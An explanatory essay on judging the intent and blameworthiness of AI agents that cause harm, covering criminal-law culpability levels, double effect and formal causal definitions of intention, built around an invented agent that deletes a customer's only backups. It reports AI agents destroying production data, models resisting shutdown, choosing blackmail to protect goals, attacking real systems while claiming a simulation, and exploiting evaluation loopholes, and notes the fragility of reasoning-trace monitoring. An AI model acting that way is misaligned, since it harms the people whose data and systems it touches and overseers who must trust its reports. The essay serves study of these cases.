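# How observers attribute intent to AI agents that cause harm while pursuing a goal

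## What it means to say an AI agent meant to do harm

When somebody causes harm, other people want to know whether they meant to. Criminal law grades the possible states of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"), and philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people decide whether harm was intended. The same question comes up about AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent can destroy data or break into a website during a task that nobody thought dangerous. Observers then call it malicious, reckless, careless or blameless, sometimes based on the same few facts.

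In an invented case, a company that stores data for other businesses runs an AI agent on its servers. An engineer tells the agent to free up disk space before a software release at six o'clock. The agent finds a large folder, deletes it, and reports that there is now plenty of room. The folder held a customer's only backups, and the customer can't recover them. Did the agent mean to destroy them?

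The description leaves this open, because it covers only what the agent did. Real cases are much the same. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that the agent had gone "rogue". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the agent deleted the data "mistakenly" after misinterpreting a routine task.

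### Four levels of culpability

American criminal law has a fairly precise scale for such cases. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962, grades culpability, from most to least serious, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Scott England (2023) points out in *Stated Culpability Requirements* that more than thirty states have criminal codes that show the Code's influence. The drafters had people and corporations in mind, so applying the Code to software is only an analogy, but each level describes a different version of the backup story.

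A person acts *purposely* towards a result when bringing it about is their conscious object. Suppose the storage system automatically restores any missing backup from a second copy, so the disk fills up again within minutes. The agent notices this, finds the second copy and deletes that too. The space will stay free only if no copy survives, so the agent is now aiming to destroy every copy, which is what ruins the customer.

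*Knowledge* of a result requires awareness that it is practically certain. Suppose the folder is no longer restored automatically, and the agent has read an inventory that lists it as the only copy. The agent deletes it anyway because nothing else on the disk is as large. The customer's loss contributes nothing to the goal, since the deletion would free just as much space if other copies existed. The loss is a fully foreseen side effect, whereas the agent that hunted down the second copy needed the loss as a means. One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still have worked if the harm had not happened. Researchers have built formal tests of intention for machines from comparisons like this one.

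*Recklessness* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose now that the agent hasn't read the inventory. It recognizes that the folder might hold live backups and that checking would take a few minutes, but deletes the folder anyway. Whether the risk was justifiable depends partly on what the agent stood to gain. Taking it might be defensible if a full disk were about to make a hospital's patient records unavailable, but it is harder to defend for a software release, which can usually wait until morning. A *negligent* agent takes the same risk without noticing it, although the folder bore the customer's name and a reasonable person would have noticed. The Code requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct for both recklessness and negligence, so an ordinary mistake is not enough.

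Some harm falls below every level. Suppose somebody had mislabelled the folder as temporary files, and the inventory listed a second copy that had silently failed months before. The agent checked both the label and the inventory before going ahead. This is innocent goal pursuit, in which an agent pursuing a permitted goal causes harm that it neither foresaw nor should have foreseen.

In every one of these versions, the agent deleted the folder on purpose. The versions differ in the agent's state of mind about one further fact, that the folder held the only copy of the customer's data. The Code handles this by requiring a state of mind for each material element of an offence. England's example is an arson statute that covers anyone who knowingly damages another person's building by fire. Someone who burns down a building that they believe to be their own has not committed that offence. Similarly,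 an observer who cites the logged delete command as proof of intent has proved only that the agent meant to delete the folder, not what it believed about other copies of the data.

Two other rules in the Code bear on agents. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the state of mind that the offence requires. An agent that destroyed the last copy while wrongly believing that another existed did not do so knowingly, though it may have been negligent in holding that belief. The Code also treats awareness of a high probability that a fact is true as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it is false. This rule covers wilful blindness, where people avoid looking because they suspect what they would find. The exception for actual belief applies even to people who have talked themselves into it sincerely, and it matters a good deal for AI agents.

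### Intent without malice

The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", and the definition does not require hostility. The agent that hunts down the second copy intends the customer's loss but has nothing against the customer. It would be malicious if the disk already had plenty of room and it deleted the backups because this customer had complained about it and it wanted the customer to suffer. Malice here means wanting the harm for its own sake or out of hostility to the victim, so it is narrower than intent.

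Legal usage is less consistent. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Model Penal Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop words like "maliciously" because they have no fixed meaning. California kept the word. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts *People v. Knoller*, a 2007 case in which a woman's two dogs killed a neighbour after repeated warnings and about thirty earlier incidents. The state's supreme court held that "implied malice", which can support a conviction for second-degree murder, requires only awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life, not a desire to hurt anyone. A lawyer can therefore use "malice" to mean something wider than intent, while a newspaper reader uses it to mean something narrower.

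Some of the most prominent safety experiments on AI models concern harm as a means to a goal. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes tests in which a model either takes a harmful action, such as blackmail, or refuses and loses a goal it was protecting. A model that chooses blackmail does instrumental harm, which requires no ill will. Such harm can threaten more people than a grudge would, because a grudge has a particular target, while an agent that destroys backups whenever they are in the way might do it to anybody.

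### What an agent consists of, and the clues it leaves

An AI agent is built around a general-purpose AI model, typically a language model, that developers have trained on a very large amount of data. The model runs inside software called scaffolding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the scaffolding gives the model tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The model requests an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to select the next action.

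Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents. To qualify, a system had to work with little oversight, break a high-level objective into steps, make changes in its environment and cope with under-specified instructions. The backup agent got into trouble because its instructions were under-specified. Nobody told it which files it could delete, so it had to fill the gap itself. Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing human-like intentions to them. The words "wanted" and "knew" in the backup story need the same caution, because they are hypotheses about a machine that the evidence may or may not support.

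Investigators at least have a lot of evidence, because an agent's instructions for a task usually exist as text they can read. Nobody can list everything that a human employee's bosses and colleagues ever told them. But an agent's instructions can be ambiguous in ways that show up only afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined earlier reports that models resisted shutdown, which suggested an urge for self-preservation. One model stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority; it had been making a misguided attempt to finish its task. Ambiguity may not explain everything, since stricter wording mostly reduced the resistance without ending it in the tests that Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* covers. Instructions can also be false. In the incidents behind Anthropic's *An alignment assessment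 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

Tool records are a second source, and they can show each command in order, which an investigator studying a person would have to piece together from witnesses and traces. With the backup agent, the record should show whether it opened the inventory before it deleted the folder. But an agent can open a file without taking in the line that matters, and a command can have effects far beyond what the agent considered. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent at PocketOS deleted the database, and the cloud provider's system then wiped the backups. Someone who infers intent from the damage may overestimate how much the agent tried to destroy.

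The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer, is the most tempting evidence of intent, but it may be unreliable. Prosecutors often have to infer a human defendant's state of mind from circumstances, whereas observers can often read a model's reasoning. If the backup agent wrote that these might be the only copies but there was no time to check, it would seem clearly reckless. Neel Nanda, who leads work on the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that this access to a model's thinking is convenient but "very fragile", partly because models may know that somebody is probably monitoring what they write.

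The reasons a model writes down can also be bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In replications of the test, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The transcript alone can't settle whether such a model did "actually believe", in the sense of the Code's exception, that nobody real was at risk, because it contains a sentence that would express this belief but other answers from the same model contradict it.

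Training can also provide evidence of an agent's intent. In reinforcement learning, or reward training, developers reward the outputs they want from a model and penalise those they don't, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If developers had rewarded the backup agent for finishing on time and never for stopping to ask, that would help explain its haste. But the rewards don't show what the model learned from them. The same training might produce an agent that gives weight to deadlines in many settings, or one that has only picked up a habit of deleting the largest folder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often find loopholes in evaluations, so a model can score well without doing the task well. Outsiders also seldom have the training records. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their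 index.

Investigators can also run the same agent through the same situation hundreds of times, which is impossible with a person, and calculate how often it acts harmfully. But as *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* points out, a blackmail rate measures how often a model blackmails and doesn't explain why.

### State of mind, blame and payment

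Even if all the clues indicated that the backup agent had acted knowingly, and everyone accepted this, it would not follow that the agent deserves blame or that any particular party should compensate the customer. People often treat these as one question, though the answers can easily differ.

Determining what state the agent was in is a hard factual question. After the 2026 security test, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute were not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Blame can fall on someone other than whoever or whatever directly caused the harm. In *Knoller*, the dogs killed the victim, and the court examined the owner's state of mind. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before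 release* describes a Swedish television series that lost a finished season in 2026. Unnamed sources told a newspaper that an AI agent had deleted it, while the broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor". An agent may well have deleted the files while the fault lay with whoever gave it access or failed to keep a backup.

Compensation can be awarded without resolving either of the other questions. Just Security describes a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. Air Canada's defence was that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline. The tribunal disagreed, ruling that an airline must answer for whatever appears on its own website. Under that reasoning, what the chatbot "knew" did not matter. It is harder to decide who should face criminal punishment, and Just Security warns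 of cases with real victims and "no obvious person to punish".

Which of these questions matters most depends on who is asking. Members of the public want to know whether to be angry and whether to trust the system again, often with little more than press coverage to go on. Chris Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported on the British test under a headline in which the agents went "rogue". The outcome may also sway the public, since psychologists have found that people more readily call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. Courts need an answer to decide guilt, the seriousness of an offence, or liability for a loss. The defendant is a person or a company, so a criminal court would use the agent's records mainly as evidence of what the humans knew and should have known.

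AI laboratories and the government testers who examine their models are trying to predict what a model will do next. In a post on its own investigation, the AI Security Institute argued that it is important to understand "if, when, why, and how" models take unintended actions during long tasks without human supervision (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) asks what the behaviour reveals about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend. The right fix for the backup agent depends on whether it knew it was doing harm. If it did not, the storage company should fix its labels and inventory, but if it did, the developer has a problem that will turn up on other companies' servers.

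A laboratory also has reason to treat mistakes differently than a court does. A sincere belief that nobody real was at risk could clear a human defendant of a charge that requires knowledge. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a model's mistakes repeatedly favour finishing the task, the developer has to fix those mistakes too.

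## Definitions of intention that can be tested on a machine

Philosophers debated the difference between a means and a side effect for centuries before anyone wanted to apply it to software. In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend to save their own life and do not intend to kill. His argument grew into the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would not be permissible to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

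The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's version, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Terror Bomber attacks a school to kill the children and frighten the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door. He has worried about the children and decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Both pilots know that the children will die, but only Terror Bomber's plan depends on their deaths.

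Traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect also require that the act is not wrong in itself and that there is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm. The Stanford entry adds that plausible versions require agents to look for less harmful alternatives. An AI agent that knowingly deletes a customer's only backups to make room for a software release would fail the last two conditions, since the release could wait and the agent could have asked. Harm used as a means can also be permissible, as when surgeons amputate limbs to save lives. So classifying a harm as a means or a side effect doesn't settle whether it was permissible. Bratman wrote that he was interested in the commonsense psychology behind the distinction rather than the moral principle, and that psychology is also the part one might hope to test on a machine.

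### Bratman's marks of intention

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. On this view, an agent with an intention has to work out how to carry it out, rules out options that conflict with it, and keeps track of whether its efforts are working, trying again if they are not. Terror Bomber has to find out when the children are in class. He can't also adopt a plan that would get the school evacuated, and if his bombs miss, he has a reason to go back. If the children next to the munitions plant were away on a trip, Strategic Bomber would have no reason to change his plan.

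Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned these ideas into a formal logic for artificial agents. They treat an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it has achieved the goal, learned that the goal is impossible or lost its reason for pursuing it. In this logic, an agent need not intend every side effect it foresees.

An investigator could look for Bratman's marks in the backup agent's tool records. If the agent searches for the second copy, passes over a fix that would have left it in place, and afterwards checks that no copy has reappeared, it shows all three marks with respect to destroying every copy. An agent that deletes a folder it knows to be the only copy, and moves on, shows none of them with respect to the customer's loss. The marks are less useful for short tasks. Deleting a folder takes one command, and if the first attempt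 succeeds, the records don't show whether the agent would have tried again.

In ordinary language, "Did it do that intentionally?" and "Did it intend that?" can have different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned. Most people would agree that he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted to hurt them. The formal definitions below mostly concern "Did it intend that?", or what philosophers call the intention *with which* somebody acts.

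### The problem of closeness

The agent that tracks down the second copy needs only that no copy remains on the company's disks, though it is natural to describe it as needing the customer's loss. If the customer had a backup on tape, the space would still be freed and nobody would be ruined. A determined defender of the agent could therefore claim that it intended to remove some files and merely foresaw the ruin.

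Some harms lie so close to the agent's means that calling them side effects seems like cheating, but there is no agreed rule for how close is too close. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, traces it to an article by Philippa Foot on abortion and double effect. The Stanford entry on double effect gives the example of a doctor who ends a pregnancy to save the mother. Defenders of the doctrine have traditionally said that the doctor intends the death of the fetus in an abortion but only foresees it when removing a cancerous womb. Critics reply that one could describe the death as a regretted side effect in both cases, or as part of the means in both.

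Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its purpose through their involvement, even if the harm itself is not useful. This test would apply to a person who shoves a soldier onto a grenade to protect everybody else. It is harder to apply to the backups. The agent deliberately does something to the customer's data, and if that counts as involving the customer, it also counts in the version where there was no second copy to hunt for. Quinn's test would then group together two cases that the distinction between means and side effects separates. I can think of no natural reading of the backup story on which both proposals give the same pair of answers.

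### Why harm can be useful to an agent that has nothing against anyone

Philosophers' examples tend to involve people with strong motives, but an AI agent may have no motive beyond its task. The argument that harm could still help such an agent complete its task goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it the instrumental convergence thesis.

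An agent could have almost any final goal, but certain conditions make success more likely for a wide range of goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the ones Bostrom identified: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that can work out the consequences of its actions will notice this and, other things being equal, favour actions that secure those conditions. But people may want to switch the agent off, or may own resources it could use. Unless its goal gives enough weight to their interests, the agent then has a reason to act against them, even if it has no hostility towards them.

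Proponents of the argument accept that it has exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. A more serious objection is that something can be useful for many goals without most agents seeking it. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Gallow calculated what would follow if an agent's desires were picked at random, and found that the agent would be biased towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, though not guaranteed to do either. The biases did not favour survival, for which Gallow would give no better than even odds.

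Mathematical results haven't ended the dispute. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a theorem that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. Roughly, a position that leaves more options open is best for more of the possible goals. But developers don't choose an agent's goal at random, and real agents are not optimal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a thesis strong enough to support the fear of an existential catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the power-seeking thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

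These objections mostly concern how often agents will seek power and how much they will seek, so they matter less to someone investigating a single deletion. Even if destroying a second copy were useful for only a few goals, an agent with one of those goals would be using the destruction as a means, and its lack of malice would not be evidence that it lacked intent.

### Holding an outcome fixed

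The closeness problem persists partly because people argue about it using descriptions, and different descriptions can give different answers. Some computer scientists have tried to replace the descriptions with a calculation. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) begins with a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations for how they affect each other. It adds the probabilities the agent assigns to different possible states of the world, and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent values it. The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome.

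Formally, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if *O* is part of some set *O′* for which

Σ Pr(s) · u(a, s) ≤ max Σ Pr(s) · u(a′, s, O′ₐ)

Here *s* is one way the world might be, Pr(*s*) is the probability the agent gives it, *u* is the agent's utility, and Σ sums over every *s*. The left side is the expected utility of *a*, the action the agent took. On the right, *a′* is an alternative action, and "max" selects the best alternative from a chosen list called the reference set. O′ₐ means that the outcomes in *O′* keep the values *a* would have given them, even though the agent does *a′* instead. The set *O′* must also be minimal, so that the inequality fails for any smaller set. The inequality means that if the agent would get the outcomes it was after anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as *a*.

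Take the agent that has read the inventory and knows that the folder is the only copy. Let free space be worth 10 to it, let the deletion cost it 1 in effort, and let it mildly dislike the customer's loss, at minus 2. Deleting the folder is worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and leaving it alone is worth 0, so the agent deletes. (All the results are certain here, so the sums have only one term.)

If the space were already free, leaving the folder would be worth 10 and deleting it 7, so the agent would not delete it. It therefore intended to free the space. If the customer's loss were certain anyway, leaving the folder would be worth −2 and deleting it would still be worth 7, so the agent would still delete it. It therefore did not intend the loss. Holding both outcomes fixed makes leaving the folder worth 8, which is also more than 7, but fixing the free space is enough by itself to change the agent's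 decision, so the minimality rule excludes the loss. The rule stops every harmless or regretted by-product from counting as intended.

When the second copy is added to the example, the agent intends that no copy survives. If it could leave the second copy alone and somehow still have no copy survive, the space would stay free, the customer would still lose the data, and the agent would get 10 − 2 = 8, which is better than 7. The agent still does not intend the customer's loss, as long as the model has separate variables for "no copy survives" and "the customer loses the data". If the modeller merges them into one variable, the agent intends the loss.

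So the closeness problem returns as a decision about how many variables to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this when they discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless it hits a man on a looped side track. A person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the hit and his death, but intends to kill him if a single variable covers both. They suggest that the single variable is appropriate if the person can't even imagine hitting the man without killing him. For the backups, one might ask whether the agent ever represented the files as something other than the customer's only data, but answering that requires evidence about the agent that the formula doesn't provide.

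Observers can also disagree about which alternatives belong in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, suppose the backup agent could have moved the folder to slower storage, which would have freed the same space after the deadline. The agent deleted the folder to free space if the alternative was doing nothing, but to save time if the alternative was moving the folder. Deleting it to save time sounds much worse to the customer.

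The same inequality covers malice. An agent with a grudge might value the customer's loss at 10 when the disk already has plenty of room. If the loss is guaranteed anyway, the agent has no reason to delete anything, so it intends the loss. The formula does not distinguish this agent from one that uses a harm as a means, since both intend the harm. To tell them apart, a tester would have to guarantee the agent's assigned goal and see whether it still tried to harm the customer.

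### Putting a number on blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately, and intention does not enter into it. The degree of blameworthiness of doing *a* rather than *a′*, for a bad outcome φ, is

db(a, a′, φ) = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

where δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)), the amount by which the action made the outcome more likely. The function *c* gives the expected cost of an action to the agent, such as time, effort or danger. *N* is a number, larger than the cost of any available action, that sets how far cost can excuse. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative it had.

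Suppose deleting the folder has a 0.9 chance of destroying data that the customer can't recover, while clearing out smaller files has a 0.1 chance and costs 2 more. With *N* at 10, δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the cost factor is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, and the blameworthiness is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the agent could also have asked the engineer, with no risk but at an extra cost of 5, that comparison gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the blameworthiness remains 0.64, the higher of the two.

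A larger *N* gives cost less weight. The figure rises to 0.784 when *N* is 100, and would be 0.4 if *N* were 4 (assuming no action cost as much as 4). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective, so 0.64 is useful for comparing actions under the same assumptions but means little alone.

Blameworthiness can be calculated from the probabilities an agent should have had instead of its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would do this for a doctor who sincerely thought a drug was safe but had never read a warning about it. If the backup agent guessed that the risk was 0.3 because it hadn't opened the inventory, its blameworthiness would be only 0.16 using its own estimate, but 0.64 using the inventory's numbers. The difference roughly measures how much its failure to look matters.

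If the customer's loss was certain whatever the agent did, δ is 0 and so is the blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a poisoner who is sure that, if he held back, somebody would persuade him to shoot the victim instead. They accept that he has no blameworthiness for the death, although he intends it, and find this reasonable because nobody is ever that certain. Similarly, if each of many fishermen expects the others to overfish, each may have little blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock, while the group's is close to 1. A company running dozens of agents on one disk might face the same problem.

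### Changing the world and watching the agent

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the idea of holding outcomes fixed but find two faults in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get from affecting a variable to intending a particular result. The earlier definition requires the intended result to be the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which scores highest of all, though the algorithm can't make it happen. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the viewing time it gets from a sleeping user and does not intend to keep a waking user watching, even though that is why it chose the videos.

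Their own definition compares policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation. An agent following a policy π intentionally causes outcomes *O* in a situation *e* if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with Y fixed as under π in W]

*E* is the expected value, ΣU is the agent's total utility, and *Y* is a set of variables that includes *O*. *W* specifies the situations in which each variable is fixed, and must include *e* for the outcomes in *O*. Both *Y* and *W* must be as small as possible, which excludes lucky results, so the algorithm intends the viewing time only where its recommendation caused it.

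Ward and colleagues prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent that is sure the customer's loss will happen regardless therefore can't intend it, which is hard to reconcile with what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say about the poisoner. The dependence on the agent's own model also explains a well-known puzzle that both papers discuss. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but didn't intend to kill him that way. Ward and colleagues also link the definition to instrumental goals by proving that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. A robot that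 fetches coffee and resists being switched off on the way intends to resist as well as to fetch the coffee.

Nobody can read the utilities of most real systems, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version. Let *M* be the agent's environment and let Γ(M) be the policy that the agent adopts in it. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed as under π in W)

with the same requirement that *Y* and *W* be minimal. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. For the backup agent, this could be as simple as attaching an empty disk and running the task again. The two versions are equivalent if the agent always acts optimally, however the environment changes, and departs from an alternative only for a strictly better result. Without some such assumption the behavioural test is very permissive. A thermostat stops heating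 a room that is already warm, and would pass.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far right of each level. One trained agent kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not been trying to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. This is the most convincing use of the test, because only the coin's position changes.

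Their demonstrations with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, are less conclusive. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it advised taking the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the person medical attention. When GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user said the word, but not when the user said "apple". When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". Each demonstration is a single exchange, and the researchers themselves judged whether a reply had changed in meaning.

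In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that result was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

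The backup agent could easily produce the same false result. If an investigator told the agent that the customer's backups were lost anyway, the mention of backups might make it stop and ask for advice. The investigator would then conclude from the test that the agent had been trying to ruin the customer, when the warning had made it careful. A third run that mentions the backups without guaranteeing their loss would help separate the two explanations. Investigators of real incidents have used related methods, restarting a model from a recorded point with edited evidence.

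### Side effects that the law treats as intended

Under the tests so far, an agent that is certain it will destroy a customer's only data does not intend the loss if it would have achieved its goal equally well without it. Courts have long resisted that conclusion. The standard example comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique or indirect intent towards the deaths, while direct intent concerns what a person aims at. In England and Wales a jury may find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he appreciated that. The nearest category in the *Model Penal Code* is knowledge.

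Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the bomber and finds, as expected, that he intends the payout and not the deaths. Ashton then adds a definition for side effects. If an agent does *a* and directly intends some outcome ô, it obliquely intends a separate outcome *o\** if either

Pr(o\* if a) > C, or Pr(o\* if a, given ô) > C

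where Pr is the agent's own probability and *C* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent's utility does not appear anywhere.

The second condition covers plans that are unlikely to succeed. Ashton's bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, so the passengers will probably survive, but they will die if the plan works. Suppose the backup agent has a 5% chance of getting past a permission check, and the customer's loss is 98% likely if the deletion goes through. With *C* at 0.95, the first condition fails because the overall chance of loss is only 4.9%, but the second holds, so the agent obliquely intends the loss. Without the second condition, an agent could attempt any number of harmful plans that were unlikely to succeed and never count as intending the harm.

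Many cases depend on the value of *C*. The earlier risk of 0.9 counts as oblique intent if *C* is 0.85 but not if it is 0.95. "Virtual certainty" suggests a high threshold, so an agent that knowingly runs a 90% risk of ruining a customer would be only reckless.

The formula also includes outcomes that would have happened anyway, because it never compares the action with an alternative. If the customer's data was going to disappear at midnight whatever the agent did, the first condition still holds. Elsewhere Ashton does require a causal link. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists it among the features that any definition should have and includes it in the verbal definition of oblique intent, so anyone using the formula should add it back.

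That second paper also defines direct intent, drawing more on courts than on philosophers. The agent must have had a choice, be able to observe or infer the result, and foresee that its action could cause it. It must also aim at the result, either explicitly or "implicitly", and an implicit aim requires only that some alternative was foreseeably less likely to cause the result. Ashton argues that courts already infer intent like this, for instance when somebody knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Read literally, however, the implicit-aim rule would mean that the backup agent directly intended any loss it foresaw, even an unlikely one, because it could have left the folder alone. That would leave almost nothing for oblique intent or recklessness to cover. Ashton's explicit aim is closer to the other definitions, as is a separate rule that an agent directly intends any result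 its goal requires.

### Where the definitions disagree and what they need

The table applies the definitions to the customer's loss in four versions of the backup story. It sets *C* at 0.95 and *N* at 10, and assumes that a safer alternative costs 2 more. In the first two versions, the loss is certain if the agent acts and would not happen if it chose the alternative.

| What happened | Tests of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and Ward and colleagues | Oblique intent under Ashton's formula | Blameworthiness |
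|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes what it knows is the only copy | Not intended | Yes | 0.8 |
| The agent hunts down a second copy to keep the space free | Intended only if the model merges the loss with the destruction of the copies | Yes, if the loss is a separate outcome | 0.8 |
| The agent takes a 0.9 risk of loss instead of 0.1 | Not intended | No | 0.64 |
| The agent knows that the loss will happen anyway | Not intended | Yes, unless one adds a causal link | 0 |

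The disagreement in the top row is probably the most important in practice. Ashton expects algorithms to cause criminal harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they focus narrowly on an objective and lack common sense. A company that tested its agents only for direct intent could certify one that knowingly destroyed customers' data as a side effect of its task.

The definitions also need different evidence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention requires the agent's probabilities and its utility for every combination of outcomes, including some that could never occur. For example, Ashton asks whether the plane bomber should get credit for an insurance payout in a world where the plane never exploded. A language model has no table of utilities, so an investigator would have to estimate its utilities from its choices. Cases with several agents are harder still. *Reasoning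 about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts the definition to them but assumes that all the agents know the structure of the game, and agents working for different companies often won't.

The behavioural test requires access to the same agent, a copy of its environment, and enough runs to distinguish a change of policy from ordinary variation in the model's output, but it doesn't require utilities. It also assumes that the investigator and the agent divide the world up in the same way, and the failed test with the translation shows how easily that assumption can be wrong.

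To test for oblique intent, an investigator needs only the agent's estimate of the risk and a threshold. Ashton thought in 2021 that an algorithm's judgements of what it could foresee would be "presumably perfectly observable" to anybody with access. That may be true of a program that stores explicit forecasts, but Ashton concedes that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Whether a language model has measurable beliefs is a separate question. An agent might also learn an inaccurate model of the world. Ashton raises the possibility that algorithms could avoid intending crimes by misjudging how likely the results are. Under every definition here that relies on the agent's own beliefs, such an agent would not count as intending the crime.

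That problem affects blameworthiness least, because an investigator can use the probabilities the agent should have assigned. For the backups, the investigator would find out how often folders like this one turn out to be the only copy, what the inventory listed, and how long it would have taken to read.

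## Experiments on when people say a machine acted intentionally

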